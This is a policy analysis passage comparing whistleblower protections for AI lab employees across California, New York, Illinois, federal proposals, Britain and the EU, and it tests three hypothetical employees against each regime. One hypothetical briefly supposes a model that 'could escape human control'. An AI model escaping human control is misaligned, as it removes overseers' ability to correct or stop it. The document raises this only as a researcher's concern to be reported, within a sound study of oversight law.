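California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in any job. It protects those who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 confirms that staff outside its definition of "covered employee" can use the general law to report breaches of SB 53. Section 1102.5 therefore protects an engineer with no safety duties who reports that a lab has broken its framework, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law.

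SB 53 offers a partial way around this, because it forbids developers to make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If a lab publicly calls a risk small and a researcher has evidence that it is large, the researcher could report the statement as a possible breach. This would not help if the lab had admitted the danger or said nothing about it. A statement made reasonably and in good faith isn't a breach, though the researcher would need only reasonable cause to think that it was one.

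Another California law, SB 497, makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of the worker's protected report, courts presume the punishment is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act regulates frontier developers, but its final version has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Section 740 of the state's general Labor Law partly makes up for this by protecting employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law. A model trainer in a New York office may be better protected than a colleague in the same job in California, even though California has a law specific to AI.

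Illinois included whistleblower rules in its frontier AI law, SB 315. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to people who use it, and send officers and directors a summary every quarter. Staff can also use the state attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports, and lets covered employees use a state hotline, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois rules as an improvement on California's.

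### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress with support from both parties. It would protect far more people than SB 53 and set a lower threshold for danger.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
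| Breaches of law | Breaches of SB 53's transparency rules | Breaches of any federal law in developing, deploying or using AI |
| Other dangers | A danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | A failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
| Weak security | Covered if it creates a catastrophic risk or breaks the transparency rules | Any lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI |
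| Outside recipients | State attorney general and federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, the US attorney general and members of Congress |
| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees, plus remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation |

Under the bill, an employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial. No contract could waive these rights or require the employee to go to arbitration first. The bill offers no cash rewards, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for people who report securities fraud.

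Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to strengthen it. They work for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. They object to the words "failure to appropriately respond" because an employee would have to prove both that there was a danger and that the employer responded inadequately. They also fear that a company could use any token response as a defence.

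This objection seems somewhat overstated. The bill protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is a violation, so the employee would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But a researcher may not know what managers have done about a problem, and the extra words would give a company another point to dispute.

The gap in protection is clearer for outside testers. Labs often let independent organisations evaluate a model before release, sometimes through an unpaid partnership. Staff at these organisations are neither employees nor contractors of the lab, even though they may discover that it reported only the favourable results. Gitau and colleagues point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Act were dismissed, many because the employee worked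 for a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the Act's protection to those employees.

The bill's remedies also don't mention shares. In self-reported data, median total pay for engineers at Anthropic was about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Courts disagree about whether an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover unvested shares, so double back pay might replace only part of the loss. The bill also does nothing for staff whose visas depend on their jobs. They could have to leave the country long before a court ordered reinstatement.

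Grassley has tried several ways to pass the bill. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September Grassley sought unanimous consent, which can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

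In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a separate proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would protect whistleblowers and block state regulation of AI development for three years (Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*). They later split it into 11 bills. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

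That could remove some protection even if SB 53's whistleblower rules survived. California makes frameworks binding, so an employee can report a violation of one as a breach of law. Such a violation might no longer be illegal unless a federal law also made frameworks binding.

### Securities rules on gagging clauses

American securities law already restricts gagging clauses. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. A company can break the rule just by using a contract that would discourage such reports, even if it never enforces the contract and nobody is silenced.

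The rule covers private companies too. In 2023 the commission fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI insiders invoked the same protections in their 2024 complaint about the company's agreements.

Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. It covers a report about a dangerous model only if the facts suggest such a violation, for example because the company misled investors about the danger. The rule would not protect a researcher who told a health agency that a model could help make a pathogen.

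The federal AI bill would make a contract unenforceable against a protected report, but would not punish a company for using a clause that frightened people into silence. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17. The ban would help employees who don't know that their contract is unenforceable.

### Protected disclosures in Britain

The Employment Rights Act 1996 covers workers in any role, including former workers and many contractors. To make a protected disclosure, a worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and tends to show one of several specified kinds of failure. According to IBTimes UK, these include crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and dangers to health and safety. A danger can qualify even if it breaks no law, and there is no minimum number of victims.

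Under UK law, a protected disclosure can concern a failure that takes place abroad and breaks a foreign law. An evaluator at DeepMind in London could therefore make a protected disclosure about a breach of California's SB 53.

The worker doesn't have to be right about the law. In Babula v Waltham Forest College (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a lecturer could be protected after reporting something he reasonably but wrongly believed to be a crime. However, the worker has to disclose facts, so telling a manager only that a project is immoral would not be enough.

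The conditions become stricter when the worker goes outside the company.

| Recipient | Conditions beyond those for any protected disclosure |
|---|---|
| Employer, or a lawyer giving legal advice | None |
| An official body on the government's list | The worker reasonably believes that the matter is within the body's remit and that the information is substantially true |
| The press or public | The worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain and acts reasonably. They must also have told the employer or a listed body already, or reasonably fear retaliation. If no listed body covers the matter, a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy or hide evidence is enough |
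| The press or public, about an exceptionally serious failure | The worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain and acts reasonably. They don't have to report it elsewhere first |

A tribunal deciding whether a disclosure to the press was reasonable considers who received it, how serious the failure was and what the employer did about any earlier report. A researcher who told a newspaper about a dangerous model would have a stronger case if managers had already ignored a written warning. Publishing the model's weights to prove the point would be very hard to defend.

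The official list of recipients is a problem for AI staff because Britain has no general AI regulator. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive for workplace safety and the Information Commissioner for data protection. It also includes Members of Parliament, but only for matters within another listed body's remit. A researcher who fears a catastrophe may therefore find no suitable official recipient, and have to either tell the employer or meet the stricter tests for going public.

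Section 43J of the Act makes any agreement between a worker and an employer, including an exit or settlement agreement, void insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure. The section overrides DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism when a former researcher makes a protected disclosure, but not when they publish a general complaint about Google's ethics.

Dismissing someone for a protected disclosure is automatically unfair. The employee can bring a claim from their first day at work, and compensation is uncapped. If they apply within seven days of dismissal and seem likely to win, the tribunal can order the employer to keep paying them until the full hearing. The Act also forbids lesser punishments, such as a reduced bonus. But the worker has to bring the case, and no regulator fines employers for retaliation.

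### Reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive works through member states' national laws. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and people who work for suppliers. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally tell the whistleblower within three months what they have done about it. Staff can also go straight to an authority. If an employer punishes someone after they make a report, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason.

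Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The protection took effect on August 2, 2026. Before then, someone reporting an AI danger had to connect it to a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. A lab that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking EU law even if the same conduct is lawful in California. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects a person who reasonably but mistakenly believes there is a breach.

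The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. In November 2025 it opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches. People can write in any official EU language and attach documents. Messages are encrypted, and the AI Office can ask follow-up questions and report progress through a secure inbox even if the person stays anonymous. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom advised on the tool, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel devoted to AI. The directive treats reports to EU bodies the same as reports to national authorities.

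Anyone can send information through the tool, but protection depends mainly on where the person works. An employee in Paris can rely on French law. A DeepMind researcher in London would need to meet the British conditions for disclosing outside the company, because the AI Office is not a British regulator. Staff in San Francisco would have to rely on American law.

Unlike the American laws, the directive protects some disclosures to the press as well as those to official recipients. People can go to the press if an authority has failed to act within three months, or six in some cases. They can do so immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively.

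### Three employees compared

Suppose that three employees have worries about their lab, and that each first reports to a manager or a suitable authority.

A safety evaluator might discover that their lab has released a model without completing a test that its published framework requires. In California, this breaks SB 53 if the lab is a large developer, so the evaluator is protected without having to show that a catastrophe is possible. An evaluator in Britain could report the danger or the breach of California law. In the EU, labs use their frameworks to show that they manage systemic risk, so skipping a required test would give the evaluator reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act, although breaking a framework is not automatically a breach.

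A researcher who trains models and has no safety duties might believe that the next model could escape human control, but know of no broken law or false statement. SB 53 would protect a safety evaluator who reported this danger, but its definition of covered employees excludes this researcher. California's general whistleblower law wouldn't protect the researcher either, because it requires a suspected violation of law. The federal contractor laws might help if the lab sells to the government, but a court would have to apply them to a danger unrelated to the contract.

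British law gives this researcher a better chance, although it is debatable how probable the harm must be. The law covers information showing that someone's health or safety "is likely to be endangered". In Kraus v Penna (2003), which concerned a possible breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. On that reading, a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% would fail if the catastrophe itself had to be likely. But exposing people to a serious risk already endangers them, so the researcher could argue that the danger is certain even if the catastrophe is unlikely. In the EU, the researcher would need to suspect that the lab had breached the AI Act by failing to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

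If an engineer has no evidence of a crime or of unsafe technology, California's whistleblower laws do not protect an objection to a contract that lets an armed force use the lab's model for any lawful purpose. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't break the Act merely by having a military customer.

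Britain's law is slightly less clear because its health and safety provision covers danger to "any individual" and doesn't require a breach of law. The engineer could argue that military use endangers civilians. A tribunal would want facts about how the system creates that danger, and might doubt that Parliament meant the provision to cover lawful warfare. If the engineer learned of attacks that appeared to be war crimes, that information could qualify as evidence of a criminal offence.

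| Employee | California | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator who finds a breach of the published framework | Protected under SB 53 if the lab is a large developer | Probably protected, as a danger or a breach of foreign law | Probably protected if the facts suggest a breach of the AI Act |
| Researcher outside safety work who fears a catastrophe, with no law broken | Not protected by state law, though federal contractor laws may help | Probably protected when telling the employer, but "likely" is open to dispute | Protected only with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act |
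| Engineer who objects to a lawful military contract | Not protected | Probably not protected without evidence of a crime or a specific danger | Not protected |

The engineer may have other protection, such as British discrimination law or the American rules on protected concerted activity, but would need to meet different tests.

### Trade secrets and classified work

Companies worry that an employee could use a whistleblower law to expose valuable research. A report about a dangerous ability may have to describe how the lab trained or tested the model. American law allows people to reveal trade secrets confidentially to an official or a lawyer when reporting a suspected crime or other violation of law. That exception doesn't clearly cover a danger that breaks no law, so an AI statute that protects warnings about such dangers also needs to protect the disclosure of trade secrets as evidence.

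Under SB 53, the attorney general can pass a report to other parts of state government or the federal government, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The EU directive treats disclosing a trade secret as lawful if the whistleblower meets its conditions and reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. These rules keep most reports among officials. They address concerns about exposing sensitive information well for reports to a regulator, but poorly for disclosures to the press.

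National security is a reason both for and against wider protection. The federal bill would protect someone who reported that a foreign government could steal a model. Without that protection, an employee might keep quiet about weak security to avoid offending a manager. But a thief could use details of the same weakness if they became public.

Whistleblower laws offer less protection to staff who do classified work. The federal bill protects only "lawful" acts, so an employee could not use it to justify giving classified papers to someone without clearance. British law does not protect disclosures that are themselves crimes, which include many breaches of the Official Secrets Acts. California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. A secrecy term in a Pentagon contract might therefore override parts of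 the state's protection, although the company would have to show a real conflict.

Staff on classified projects need to report concerns to an official with clearance. Members of Congress and inspectors general can often receive these reports, but a general channel for AI concerns may not be able to accept classified information.

### False alarms

A researcher who sees only part of a project may raise a false alarm. For example, a researcher might report that an early version of a model gives useful advice about weapons, not knowing that another team removed this ability before release. Investigating the report would take time, and a leak could damage the company's reputation even if the report proved wrong. A reasonable-belief test would still protect the researcher from retaliation.

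SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion reduces the number of such reports, but it also discourages warnings about smaller disasters and early signs of large ones. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the federal bill's "substantial and specific" standard is a better filter because federal employees have used it for decades without courts requiring them to show a catastrophe. That record is encouraging, but AI risks are often less specific than a faulty aircraft part or an unsafe drug, so an employee who can point to a test result will meet the standard more easily than one who fears where the technology is heading.

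A confidential report to an official usually does a company little harm if it is wrong. A public disclosure can do more, so it makes sense to require more evidence for one, as Britain does. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect public disclosures when other channels have failed, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the employee reasonably believes that official reporting would be futile. They would exclude classified information. The futility condition is the easiest to abuse, since an employee who has lost an argument with managers may conclude that nobody will listen. Requiring employees to try an outside regulator first would reduce that problem, provided the regulator could respond quickly.

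Employers also fear that staff who expect to be fired will file a report to protect themselves. This is a fair objection to the 90-day presumption of retaliation that Gitau and colleagues want to add to the federal bill. But companies control the records and can usually find another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing alone can't show who is right. A presumption would make the company produce its evidence, and the company could still win if records from before her objections supported its account.

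Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a lab with revenue of $5 billion. They also propose prison terms for managers who knowingly retaliate against whistleblowers. Ordinary back pay is trivial for a company that size, so there is a good case for larger fines. The argument for prison is weaker, because managers might become afraid to discipline a whistleblower even for unrelated misconduct.
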